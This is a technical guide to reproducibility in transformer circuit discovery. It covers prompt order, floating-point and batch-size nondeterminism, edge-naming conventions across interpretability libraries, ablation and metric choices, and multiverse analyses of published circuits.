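A few-shot prompt gives the model some solved examples before the question, such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:". Putting "big: small" first changes neither the examples nor the right answer. But it changes the activations at almost every position, because in an autoregressive transformer the activations at each word depend on the words before it. A list of the examples therefore doesn't fully specify the prompt unless it also gives their order, since five examples can be arranged in 120 ways.

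A team can put the examples in the same order in every prompt, in which case its circuit describes the model's behaviour with that order, or give each prompt a random order and average over the prompts. Both are reasonable, but the random orders have to be drawn once and saved with the prompt text, because a script that redraws them each time it loads the data gives every run different prompts. The clean and corrupt prompts in a pair also need the same order. Otherwise they differ in more than the detail under study, and edges that carry information about an example's position will get high scores.

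### Rounding and batch size

Even after a team has fixed all of this, its reruns may still differ in the last few digits. Floating-point addition is not associative, so a sum can depend on which numbers the computer adds first. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

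Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

Horace He shows that the results of a model's forward pass vary because the number of prompts in the batch changes. A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish, but this is mostly wrong for the forward pass. When He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, he got exactly the same result each time.

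Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the GPU, can add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add the parts at the end. As a result, the same prompt can get slightly different activations depending on how many others are in its batch.

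In one test, He multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products that nearly cancelled out, and their absolute values added up to about two billion. The error was less than one part in a million of that total, but much larger relative to what was left after the cancellation. The same applies to an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others, because cancellation makes its average small without making the rounding error small.

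Padding can also change the order of addition. If the sentences in a batch differ in length, the script adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. Attention ignores the filler, but the kernel adds up contributions from the sequence in blocks, and filler at the start can push the words into different blocks. Horace He describes a related case in which a program handles 128 positions in groups of 80 and 48. With blocks of 32, that takes five blocks instead of four, which changes the order of addition. Padding can also cause a bug in GPT-2, which has a separate vector for each position. If the script puts filler first and doesn't correct the position numbers, the model receives a different input.

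All this concerns the forward pass, which is all that ACDC and activation patching need. With the same batches, hardware and software, they should give identical results every time. EAP and EAP-IG also need gradients. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one common gradient operation, the backward pass of FlashAttention (a fast way of computing attention), often does depend on which core finishes first. So two identical EAP runs can give different results. PyTorch, the library behind most of this research, has a setting, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, that selects repeatable versions of operations where they exist, but it doesn't make the results independent of batch size.

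Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model always chose its most probable next token, yet it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Rounding had no visible effect until two options were almost equally probable.

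All 1,000 answers were identical when the kernels always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. These fixed-order kernels make the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 texts took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the fixed-order kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed. These figures are for generating text, and the slowdown could be different for attribution.

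Most circuit researchers don't need batch-invariant kernels, because they can use the same batches every time. A company that serves many users can't do this, since it doesn't control how many requests arrive at once. The kernels are useful to researchers if a second team has less memory and must use smaller batches. Even then, a different GPU or PyTorch version may change the last digits of the scores, so two laboratories with different equipment should aim to find the same circuit edges rather than identical scores.

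### Two edges at the cutoff

Selecting the top edges by score can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different set of edges. Suppose a team keeps 200 edges, and the edges ranked 200 and 201 score 0.0041237 and 0.0041236. An error of one in the last digit can make them tie, and a slightly larger error can swap them. The circuits with and without this swap have a Jaccard index of 199/201, or 0.99. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to explain an index of 0.6, at least when the method simply ranks the edges instead of choosing them one after another.

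Exact ties are common at low precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, has only 128 different values between 0.0039 and 0.0078. If a team stores the scores of 32,491 edges in this format, many of them will be equal, and the circuit will depend on how the sorting routine orders equal values. Some routines keep tied edges in their input order, but others don't guarantee this.

A team can settle this with a fixed rule:

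1. Save the score of every edge on every prompt, and average them in 64-bit precision, going through the prompts in the stored order.
2. Sort the edges by the absolute value of the average, from largest to smallest.
3. If two averages are equal, put the edge with the earlier sender first, by layer and then by head number. If the senders are the same, compare the receivers and then their inputs (query, key, value).
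4. Keep the first $n$ edges, and report the gap between the scores in places $n$ and $n+1$.

Python's `math.fsum` is a good choice for the first step, summing the scores over prompts, because it rounds only once, at the end, so the order of the prompts doesn't affect the sum. The rule can't remove differences that arise inside the model, so the score gap between the last edge kept and the first edge dropped is worth reporting. If repeated runs change the scores by more than this gap, the last edge in the circuit is there by chance, and the paper should mark it as borderline. Rounding the scores to fewer digits before sorting doesn't solve the problem, because two nearly equal scores can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

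### Storing the order instead of the seed

Many papers give only a seed, which is as unreliable a record of an order as it is of a random draw. With the same seed, the order will change if someone adds a line that picks a random name before the shuffle, and it may change if they move the shuffle from the CPU to the GPU. Nothing in the output shows that the order has changed.

A stored permutation is the list of prompt IDs in the order the script used them. For 1,000 prompts with IDs from 0 to 999, it takes up about 4 kilobytes. It doesn't depend on any library, and a second team can compare it with its own list. The batch size, the padding side and what the script did with an incomplete last batch belong next to it. The seed is still worth recording, because it's some evidence that nobody picked the order by hand.

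### The reversal test

A short test can show whether order affects a particular pipeline. The team needs a batch size that divides the number of prompts, and it should save the score of every edge on every prompt. It runs the discovery four times:

- as normal
- again with nothing changed
- with the list of pairs reversed before it enters the script, but each clean prompt still with its own corrupt partner
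- in the original order with a different batch size, for example 25 instead of 50

| Change | What the team finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scores differ | Gradient operations that aren't repeatable, or a random draw without a seed |
| Pairs reversed | The runs used different prompts | The script shuffles or reorders before it cuts |
| Pairs reversed | A prompt's own scores change clearly | The script picks donors by position |
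| Pairs reversed | Only the averages change, in the last digits | Rounding in the sum |
| New batch size | Scores change in the last digits | Kernels that add in a different order |
| New batch size | Scores change clearly | Means computed per batch, or a padding bug |

If the batch size divides the number of prompts, reversing the list doesn't change which prompts share a batch. With 1,000 prompts in batches of 50, the last 50 become the first batch. This makes the reversed run easy to interpret, because most matrix multiplication kernels give a prompt the same result wherever it sits in the batch. But the reversed run can't detect whether a mean was computed per batch, so the run with a new batch size is still necessary.

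If only the last digits of the scores change, the team can keep its pipeline and check whether any edge crossed the cutoff. If the scores change clearly, the team should find the cause before publishing, since a second laboratory could get a different circuit just by using a smaller GPU. If all four runs give the same edges, order and batch size don't explain a disagreement with another laboratory that uses the same code, although new prompts might still produce a different circuit. For ACDC, the team needs a fifth run with the order of heads in each layer reversed, because reversing the prompts doesn't change the order of the edges.

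## Naming components so that circuits can be matched

Suppose two laboratories have used the same prompts in the same order and count the edges their circuits share with a script that compares names. One file contains `a7.h3->a9.h6<q>` and the other contains `A7.3->A9.6.Q`. Both strings stand for the connection from head 3 in layer 7 to the query input of head 6 in layer 9, but the script counts them as two different edges. Somebody will probably notice this error, because no edges match. Using the same name for different parts of the model is worse, because the false matches are harder to notice.

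### What an identifier has to settle

Researchers can number the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, and the 12 heads in each, from 0 to 11 or from 1 to 12. TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and changing the activations inside a model, counts from zero, so `blocks.0` is the first layer. "Layer 9" in a paper could therefore mean `blocks.8` or `blocks.9`.

An edge can end at a whole head or at one of its three inputs (query, key and value). Patching the edge to the whole head changes all three inputs, so it differs from patching the edge to one input in the intervention as well as the name. Suppose one laboratory finds only the edge from head 3 in layer 7 to the query of head 6 in layer 9, and another finds only the edge from the same source to that head's key. The Jaccard index of their edge lists is 0, but deleting the input labels so that both lists refer to whole heads raises it to 1.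 Restoring the labels from a whole-head edge requires a new run, because the edge doesn't show which input mattered.

Some circuits, including the one from Wang and colleagues, also distinguish word positions, but the same position number can refer to different words. Many scripts add a special token at the start of each prompt, which moves "Mary" in "When Mary and John" from position 1 to position 2, counting from 0. Position 10 also falls on different parts of the sentence in different templates. Labeling positions by the word's role, such as "second mention of the repeated name", avoids both problems if the team saves where that word is in every prompt.

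AutoCircuit, the library Miller and colleagues released with their paper, stores an edge's position in a separate field from its name. The name contains only the edge's two ends, so a script that saves just the names will merge edges that differ only in position.

GPT-2 starts each residual stream with the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for its position. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists these as separate components, `embed` and `pos_embed`, while an example in AutoCircuit's *3) Other Features* has a single source, `Resid Start`. With two sources, a researcher can test whether a head needs the word vector or only the position vector, but each edge from the single source becomes two edges.

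The arrow between two component names can also have more than one meaning. The LessWrong post *how to do patching fast* explains that when Wang and colleagues patched an edge between two heads, they included every route that passes through no components other than MLPs. In AutoCircuit, the arrow stands for the direct connection alone. Between a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 9 there are two MLPs, in layers 7 and 8, and a route can go through or around each of them. Wang and colleagues' arrow therefore covers four routes, including the direct one. Between a head in layer 0 and a head in layer 11, it would cover 2,048 routes.

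### One edge in several formats

The table below translates the edge from the opening example. CircuitKIT is the toolkit by Seth and colleagues.

| Format | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Short form common in edge-attribution code | `a7.h3` | `a9.h6<q>` |
| AutoCircuit | `A7.3` | `A9.6.Q` |
| TransformerLens, older names | `blocks.7.attn.hook_result`, head 3 | `blocks.9.hook_q_input`, head 6 |
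| TransformerLens, version 3 names | `blocks.7.attn.o.hook_in`, numbers 192–255 | `blocks.9.attn.q.hook_in`, head 6 |
| CircuitKIT | a score for head 3 in layer 7 | a score for head 6 in layer 9 |

The first two formats name an edge by joining its sender and receiver with an arrow. TransformerLens names *hooks* instead of edges. A hook is a place in the model where a researcher can read or replace an activation. One hook usually covers all 12 heads in a layer, so identifying a single head also requires an index. An example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* switches off one head with `activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0`.

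That index works only if the activation has a separate dimension for heads. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per word before the matrix multiplication that writes its output to the residual stream. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, version 3 keeps the outputs of all heads in one row until the user turns on a compatibility mode, which splits the row by head. If the row hasn't been split, the shorter index `[:, :, 3]` selects a single number from head 0 instead of all of head 3, without causing an error. The longer index in the library's example is safer because it causes an error if the head dimension is missing.

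The documentation for version 3 is also inconsistent in places. The page on model structure lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of the attention layer. The older name for the query input is `blocks.{i}.hook_q_input` on that page and `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_q_input` on the page about compatibility mode. A team should therefore save the hook names and activation shapes from its own run instead of copying them from the documentation. Shapes don't show which meaning of `attn.hook_out` is correct, but the team can check by subtraction, because the stream after attention minus the stream that enters the layer should equal the attention output.

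These names also depend on the version of TransformerLens. In April, Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library was moving to new names, such as `blocks.0.hook_in` in place of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. The old names still work as aliases, but Larson says version 4.0 may remove them. The circuit tools lag behind these releases. Seth and colleagues verified CircuitKIT with version 2.18, while AutoCircuit allows version 1.4 or later but not version 2, according to a copy of its repository data in ecosyste.ms' *auto-circuit*. A team that compares the two tools may therefore need two installations of TransformerLens.

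MIB has rules for files but not for component names. BlackboxNLP asked for one folder per combination of task and model, such as `ioi_gpt2`. Each folder contains either one file with a score for every node or edge, or nine files, one per circuit, that mark each node or edge as in or out. The nine circuits may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the edges. The files can be in JSON or PyTorch's `.pt` format. A `.pt` file can hold just an array of numbers. Each edge is then identified only by its row and column, so a second team needs the exact order of the components to read the file.

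BlackboxNLP's call doesn't define how individual edges are named, so readers have to look at its example files and the benchmark's code. One of the call's sample folder names, `arc-easy_llama3`, doesn't identify the exact model, since Llama 3 comes in several sizes and versions. The full Hugging Face identifier is better. TransformerLens now recommends it for GPT-2 as well and gives a warning for the short name `gpt2`.

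CircuitKIT stores its results in a record called `CircuitScores`. According to Seth and colleagues, it contains the task, the model, the discovery algorithm, the settings, the level of detail (whole components or neurons) and a score for each component. All of the toolkit's discovery methods produce this record, so switching methods doesn't require a new converter. But you can't recover the edges between components from their scores. If the record includes heads 7.3, 8.1 and 9.6, then 7.3 could feed 8.1, which feeds 9.6, or 7.3 and 8.1 could both feed 9.6 directly. A team that wants to compare edges has to save them separately.

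### Counting edges to check that two graphs are the same

Before comparing circuits, two laboratories can compare the number of edges in their full graphs. For GPT-2 small, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) confirmed a count of 32,491 edges both from the software and with a formula.

The formula adds up the inputs of every component. When the stream reaches layer $b$, counting from zero, it contains the starting vector and the outputs of 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) from each earlier layer. That makes $1+13b$ sources. Each of the 12 heads reads from all of them through three inputs, which gives $36(1+13b)$ edges. The MLP reads from the same sources and from the 12 heads in its own layer, which gives $13+13b$. The model's output reads from the starting vector and all 156 components. The total is

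$$\sum_{b=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13b)+(13+13b)\big]+157 = 31{,}320+1{,}014+157 = 32{,}491$$

If the word and position vectors are two separate sources, every receiver gets one more edge. There are 432 head inputs, 12 MLPs and one output, so the graph grows by 445 edges to 32,936. Other definitions give other totals:

| Graph of GPT-2 small | Edges |
|---|---|
| Three inputs per head, one embedding source | 32,491 |
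| Three inputs per head, two embedding sources | 32,936 |
| One input per head, one embedding source | 11,611 |
| One input per head, two embedding sources | 11,768 |
| As in the first row, but MLPs don't read from heads in their own layer | 32,347 |

The last row would be a mistake for GPT-2, but some models, including Pythia, run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel. Readers can also use the arithmetic to infer a definition that a paper leaves out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8 heads. This fits a graph with one embedding source and one input per head, which has 10,009 edges. With three inputs per head, the graph would have 27,545.

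Splitting the embedding often makes no difference to an EAP circuit. The clean and corrupt prompts have the same number of tokens, so their position vectors are identical. The sender's change, $z'_u - z_u$, is then zero, and so is the score of every edge from the position source. Keeping the top 200 edges therefore gives the same circuit with or without the split, but keeping 10% of the edges gives 3,249 without it and 3,293 with it. The position source can matter with zero ablation, because removing the position vector changes the model's input.

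AutoCircuit's *graph utils* can also build a separate set of edges for each token position. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens in GPT-2, which makes 454,874 edges, or 487,365 with a start token. The edge count therefore shows whether a script added a start token.

Two graphs can have the same number of edges even if their component names disagree, because renumbering the heads doesn't change the total. A stricter check is to convert both graphs to one format, list the name of every edge, sort the two lists and compare them. For GPT-2 small, each list is only about half a megabyte.

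### The same circuit numbered from zero and from one

Suppose two laboratories find the same six edges, but laboratory A numbers layers and heads from zero and laboratory B numbers them from one. Each row below gives the two laboratories' names for the same edge.

| Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|
| `input->m0` | `input->m1` |
| `m0->a5.h5<k>` | `m1->a6.h6<k>` |
| `a5.h5->a7.h3<v>` | `a6.h6->a8.h4<v>` |
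| `a7.h3->a9.h6<q>` | `a8.h4->a10.h7<q>` |
| `a9.h6->logits` | `a10.h7->logits` |
| `a10.h7->logits` | `a11.h8->logits` |

A script that compares the names finds eleven distinct names, of which the two laboratories share only one, `a10.h7->logits`. The Jaccard index is therefore 1/11, or 0.09, although the circuits are identical. The one match is also false, because the laboratories use that name for different heads.

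The script gives no error because GPT-2 small has a component for every name in both columns. A 0 anywhere in a file shows that the numbering starts at zero, and a 12 shows that it starts at one, but Laboratory B's file contains neither. For a circuit of ten randomly chosen heads, the one-based names would include a 12 about 83% of the time, so this test can easily be inconclusive for a small circuit.

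The comparison script can check for different starting numbers by also trying the second list with its layer numbers, its head numbers, or both reduced by one. A jump from 0.09 to 1 is almost certainly due to different starting numbers, but a rise from 0.09 to 0.12 could be a coincidence. It is easier to write "layers and heads count from 0" at the top of the file.

### One name for two different things

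"Neuron 500 in MLP 4" can mean two things in CircuitKIT. By default, the toolkit scores an MLP where it reads from or writes to the residual stream, so a "neuron" is one of the 768 numbers in the vector being read or written. With the setting `post_act`, a neuron is one of the 3,072 hidden units inside the MLP. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers mean the hidden units, but they chose the other default because it takes less compute and treats MLPs and attention heads alike.

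Neuron 500 exists under both definitions, but the two neurons are unrelated. Only a neuron number of 768 or higher shows which definition a file uses. Circuit sizes also differ, since 1% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small is 92 under the default and 368 under `post_act`. A neuron name should therefore include the hook at which the tool computed the score.

Grouped-query attention causes the opposite problem by giving one connection several names. In many recent models, a group of heads shares the same key and value to save memory. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads. Heads 4 to 7 share a key, so `a7.h3->a9.h4<k>` and `a7.h3->a9.h7<k>` refer to the same connection. A tool that makes a separate copy of the key for each head can patch one copy without changing the others, but the original model has no such separate connections. The copies increase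 the graph from about 806,000 edges to about 1.59 million.

Some architectures have no equivalent of these names. TransformerLens offers no separate query, key and value aliases for DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 because these models compress keys and values together, so an edge name that ends in `<k>` can't be translated directly for them.

**Weight processing.** Two copies of GPT-2 small can have different weights, and even different activations under the same hook name, while predicting the same words. TransformerLens used to rewrite a model's weights when loading it, to make them easier to analyze. Larson explains that version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the older treatment. The usual steps are:

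- Folding the layer norm. Before each head or MLP reads the stream, GPT-2 normalizes the vector, then multiplies it by learned scales and adds learned biases. Folding moves the scales and biases into the next weight matrix.
- Centering the writing weights, so that the numbers each component adds to the stream average zero.
- Centering the output weights, so that the logits average zero.
- Folding the value biases. This moves a constant from each head's output to a bias that belongs to the whole attention layer.

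For EAP on GPT-2, most of this makes no difference to the edge scores if the receiver's hook comes before the layer norm. Centering subtracts the same number $c$ from every entry of a component's output. The layer norm begins by subtracting the mean, so adding a constant to every entry of its input has no effect on the loss. The entries of the gradient $\nabla_v L$ must then sum to zero. If centering subtracts $c$ on the clean prompt and $c'$ on the corrupt one, the score changes by

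$$-(c'-c)\,\mathbf{1}^\top \nabla_v L = 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Centering the logits also leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. The argument for the writing weights doesn't carry over to models such as Llama, whose normalization doesn't subtract the mean.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. In the original model, this also removes the head's constant value bias, but if that bias has been folded into the layer's bias, it remains after the ablation. Two laboratories that "zero-ablate head 6 in layer 9" can therefore get different results from mathematically equivalent copies of GPT-2. Replacing the head's output with its value on the corrupt prompt avoids this discrepancy, because the constant is the same on both prompts.

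Old-style hook names don't prove that a team processed the weights, because TransformerLens can turn on the old names without changing the weights, using `no_processing=True`. The documentation also warns against calling the compatibility mode twice on the same model, since this repeats the centering. A team should save the setting for each processing step and the library version with the circuit.

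A team can also save a few test values so that others can check its edge names. For one sentence pair, the team patches five edges, one at a time, and records the logit difference after each. A second team then patches the edges it thinks have those names. If its five numbers match to several digits, the two teams very probably mean the same edges. If they don't match, the teams may disagree about the numbering, the inputs, the direction of the arrow or the model itself. The five edges should have large and clearly different effects, because patching any two edges that have no effect gives the same result.

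### Why learned features don't keep their names

Heads and MLPs have fixed places in a model. Many researchers now work with *features* instead, which come from a second network trained to analyze the model. The most common such network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder is similar but imitates what an MLP computes. In both cases, a feature's number is its place in the learned list.

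A feature's number in an autoencoder is arbitrary. Swapping features 12 and 4,217, along with all their weights, leaves the autoencoder's output and training loss unchanged. Training from another random start can therefore put the features in any order. Even if two runs learned identical lists of 131,072 features in independent random orders, on average only one feature would have the same number in both.

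Retraining can also change which features there are to name, as well as their numbers. Training rewards a network for reconstructing activations from a few features at a time, and more than one set of features can do this well. One run might learn a single feature for first names, while another might learn separate features for male and female names.

A single list of components can also be ambiguous. In a review of circuit research on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how models find a rhyme for "bent". The transcoders have features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as a dedicated feature for the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one feature into pieces.

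The same review compares many transcoders trained on GPT-2. One kind had 131,072 features and another 32,768, so "GPT-2 feature 20,000" could refer to a different feature in each. Verbal labels can't replace the numbers, because several features can share a label. In Gemma-2 2B, the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates several "Texas" features, so "the Texas feature" in a circuit description could be any of them.

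An unambiguous feature name needs four parts: the model, the hook where the features were learned, the exact file of trained weights, and the feature's number in that file. Two laboratories can check that they have the same file by comparing hashes. If they do, they can compare feature numbers directly, as they would compare attention heads, though their results may still depend on quirks of the training run that produced the file.

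If the files differ, the laboratories have to match the features themselves. One way is to pair each direction from the first list with the most similar unused direction from the second, and to accept the pair only if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.7. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best of 131,072 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.16, so random directions are very unlikely to produce a match above 0.7. The laboratories can then use the saved evaluation prompts to check whether the paired features respond to the same words. Features without a partner should stay in the comparison as unmatched, because dropping them would make the two circuits look more alike than they are.

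## Fixing the ablation, the metric and the circuit size

Two laboratories can use the same prompts, prompt order and edge names and still give the same circuit different scores. In their own test, Wang and colleagues found that their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) reaches 87% of the full model's performance. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in the same model in other reasonable ways and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%, so the differences came from the test settings.

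### The settings behind a score

| Setting | Common options | What a second team needs to switch options |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, noise | A new run |
| What the test replaces | Whole components (nodes) or single edges | A new run |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some | A new run |
| Metric | Logit difference, accuracy, probability, KL divergence | The output logits for each prompt |
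| Averaging | Before or after dividing by the full model's score | The metric for each prompt |
| Circuit size | A fixed number of edges, or the smallest circuit that passes a threshold | The score of every edge, and usually a new run |

**Replacement value.** Zero is the simplest value to substitute for a component's output, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since zero is not inherently neutral. Using the component's mean output or its output on a corrupt prompt keeps activations closer to their usual range. Optimal ablation, which is less common, uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

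*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason, splits a head's output on prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's mean output over a set of reference prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, mean ablation has no effect, however much the model's output depends on that vector.

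Node ablation can leave edges working that edge ablation would cut. Suppose a circuit contains heads 7.3, 8.1 and 9.6, but not the edge from 7.3 to 9.6. Ablating every node outside the circuit leaves that edge working, because both of its ends are in the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit cuts it. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for circuits specified as edges, and position-specific ablation for circuits specified at certain positions.

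A test can instead start from the corrupt prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. This is more lenient in one respect, because the restored signal can travel along edges outside the circuit.

**Metric.** If GPT-2 gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 1.7%, the logit difference is about 3.56. A circuit that gives them 6% and 0.17% has the same logit difference, so it scores 100%, even though it puts almost 94% of its probability on other words. The KL divergence between the model and this circuit would be large, because it compares all the output probabilities.

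**Averaging.** Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. With $m_i$ for the model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $f_i$ for the circuit's, the two methods are related by

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \cdot \frac{f_i}{m_i}$$

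So dividing the averages is the same as averaging the percentages with more weight on the prompts where the model is more confident. A prompt on which the model is almost undecided can dominate an unweighted average. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.5, that prompt scores 15,000%.

A team can fix the number of edges in a circuit in advance or keep adding edges until the circuit reaches a faithfulness threshold, such as 80%. With a threshold, every other setting in the table can also change the circuit's size. For example, a circuit might reach 80% with 200 edges under one metric but only with 2,000 under another.

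### Re-scoring three published circuits

Zhang and Nanda had already compared a few of these settings in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024). For example, they compared noise with values from corrupt prompts, and logit differences with probabilities. Miller and colleagues tested a larger set, and reviewed seven earlier papers and found that no two methods were the same. The method can change even within one paper. Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit by replacing connections with values from corrupt prompts, but scored it by replacing whole heads with means.

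Miller and colleagues then re-scored three published circuits, starting with IOI:

| Change to Wang and colleagues' test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use values from corrupt prompts instead of means | Lower, though the difference is not significant for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
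| Average over more corrupt prompts to get the mean | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The edge result is the most problematic for the published circuit, because Wang and colleagues described that circuit in terms of edges and positions.

A short calculation suggests why corrupt values give lower scores than means, and why larger samples give higher ones. Let $a$ be an activation on the clean prompt, and suppose the test replaces it with its average over $n$ independent corrupt prompts. If the corrupt values have mean $\mu_c$ and total variance $V$, the expected squared size of the change is

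$$\|a - \mu_c\|^2 + \frac{V}{n}$$

Using the value from a single corrupt prompt is the case $n = 1$, where $n$ is the number of prompts averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged about seven prompts per template, which leaves about a seventh of the single-prompt variance, and a very large sample leaves almost none. A smaller disturbance usually does less damage to the circuit, so the score should rise with $n$. A description of "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete without the number of prompts.

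The scores also vary widely between prompts. Even with a fixed test, the middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scores higher when the sentence begins "John and Mary" than when it begins "Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. The circuit can therefore behave unlike the model on many prompts even if its average score is 87%.

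The second circuit completes Python documentation strings in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. Edge ablation gave much better scores with mean values than with corrupt ones. Respecting token positions lowered this circuit's score but raised the IOI circuit's, so no single correction can convert scores from one test to the other.

The third circuit, in the model Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the values of all the model's components with their means, the model was right about a third of the time, as often as guessing would be. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because those values carry the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% in that test. Miller and colleagues add that the researchers who found the circuit only wanted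 to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the low score doesn't refute their findings.

This example also shows that the baseline, the performance that scores 0, can change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same kind of normalised faithfulness as Hanna and colleagues, with a fully ablated model at 0. Suppose a circuit names the right sport 60% of the time and the full model always does. With a baseline of 33%, the circuit's faithfulness is (60 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 40%, but with a baseline of 0% it is 60%.

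Miller and colleagues changed the test settings but kept each published circuit as it was. Using other settings in the original searches might have led to different circuits.

### Mahale's grid of 15,840 settings

Researchers in other fields study this problem with multiverse analysis. They analyze the data in every defensible way and see how often the conclusion changes. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, warn that readers of a study with a single pipeline can't see the other tests its authors could have run.

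Mahale applied this idea to circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026. Mahale varied seven kinds of settings, including the metric, the prompt variant and the sampling seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Crossing them gives 15,840 combinations, all for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale registered the plan publicly before the main run.

The preprint has a regulatory purpose. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation (Annex IV) on how a system reaches its decisions. Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short claim for such a document, based on the circuit's layers and size. The program always produces the same claim for the same circuit.

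Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim. Two of these runs picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of these runs. One of the two most common claims credited early layers and the other credited late layers, so two competent analysts could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

Mahale's circuits had a median overlap of 0.04. Méloux and colleagues also got a low overlap, 0.086, on another task and model by changing two settings of EAP-IG. Some of this may be due to size. The grid includes circuits of 20 edges and circuits of 10,000, and even if the larger one contains the smaller, their Jaccard index is only 0.002. But size can't explain everything, because at every size Mahale's circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance. For the same reason, the argument in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*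 that different circuits can do the same job doesn't seem to apply to these circuits.

**Which settings matter.** Mahale also calculated how far the disagreement falls when all runs share one setting:

| Setting held fixed | Fall in the rate of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Metric | 0.138 |
| Prompt variant | 0.008 |
| Sampling seed | 0.001 |

Fixing the metric appears to reduce disagreement far more than fixing the prompts or the seed, but a setting with a small number in this table can still change the claims. Suppose a coin toss decides the claim for every combination of settings and seed. Changing only the seed would then change the claim half the time. Two runs with the same seed but different settings would also disagree half the time, so fixing the seed wouldn't reduce the overall disagreement. The table shows which settings shift the claims in a consistent direction. To find out how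 often a new seed changes a result, a team has to compare runs that differ only in the seed.

Circuit size affects the disagreement more than any setting in the grid. Mahale did not set it directly, because a threshold rule determined it in each run. The disagreement falls from 73.2% to 27.5% when only circuits of the same size are compared. At fixed size, discovered circuits also gave more stable claims overall than random ones, so the searches do find something about the model. But stability can be uninformative. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same claim, probably because a circuit that large reaches most of the model.

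The study covers one model and one task, and 52.3% of the combinations produced no claim. The surviving runs are unevenly spread across metrics, which may affect the 0.138 in the table. One of the software library's seven documented discovery objectives didn't run, even on the library's own standard task. Mahale counted those runs as discards and didn't repair the code. A second team that repaired it would be analyzing a different set of circuits.

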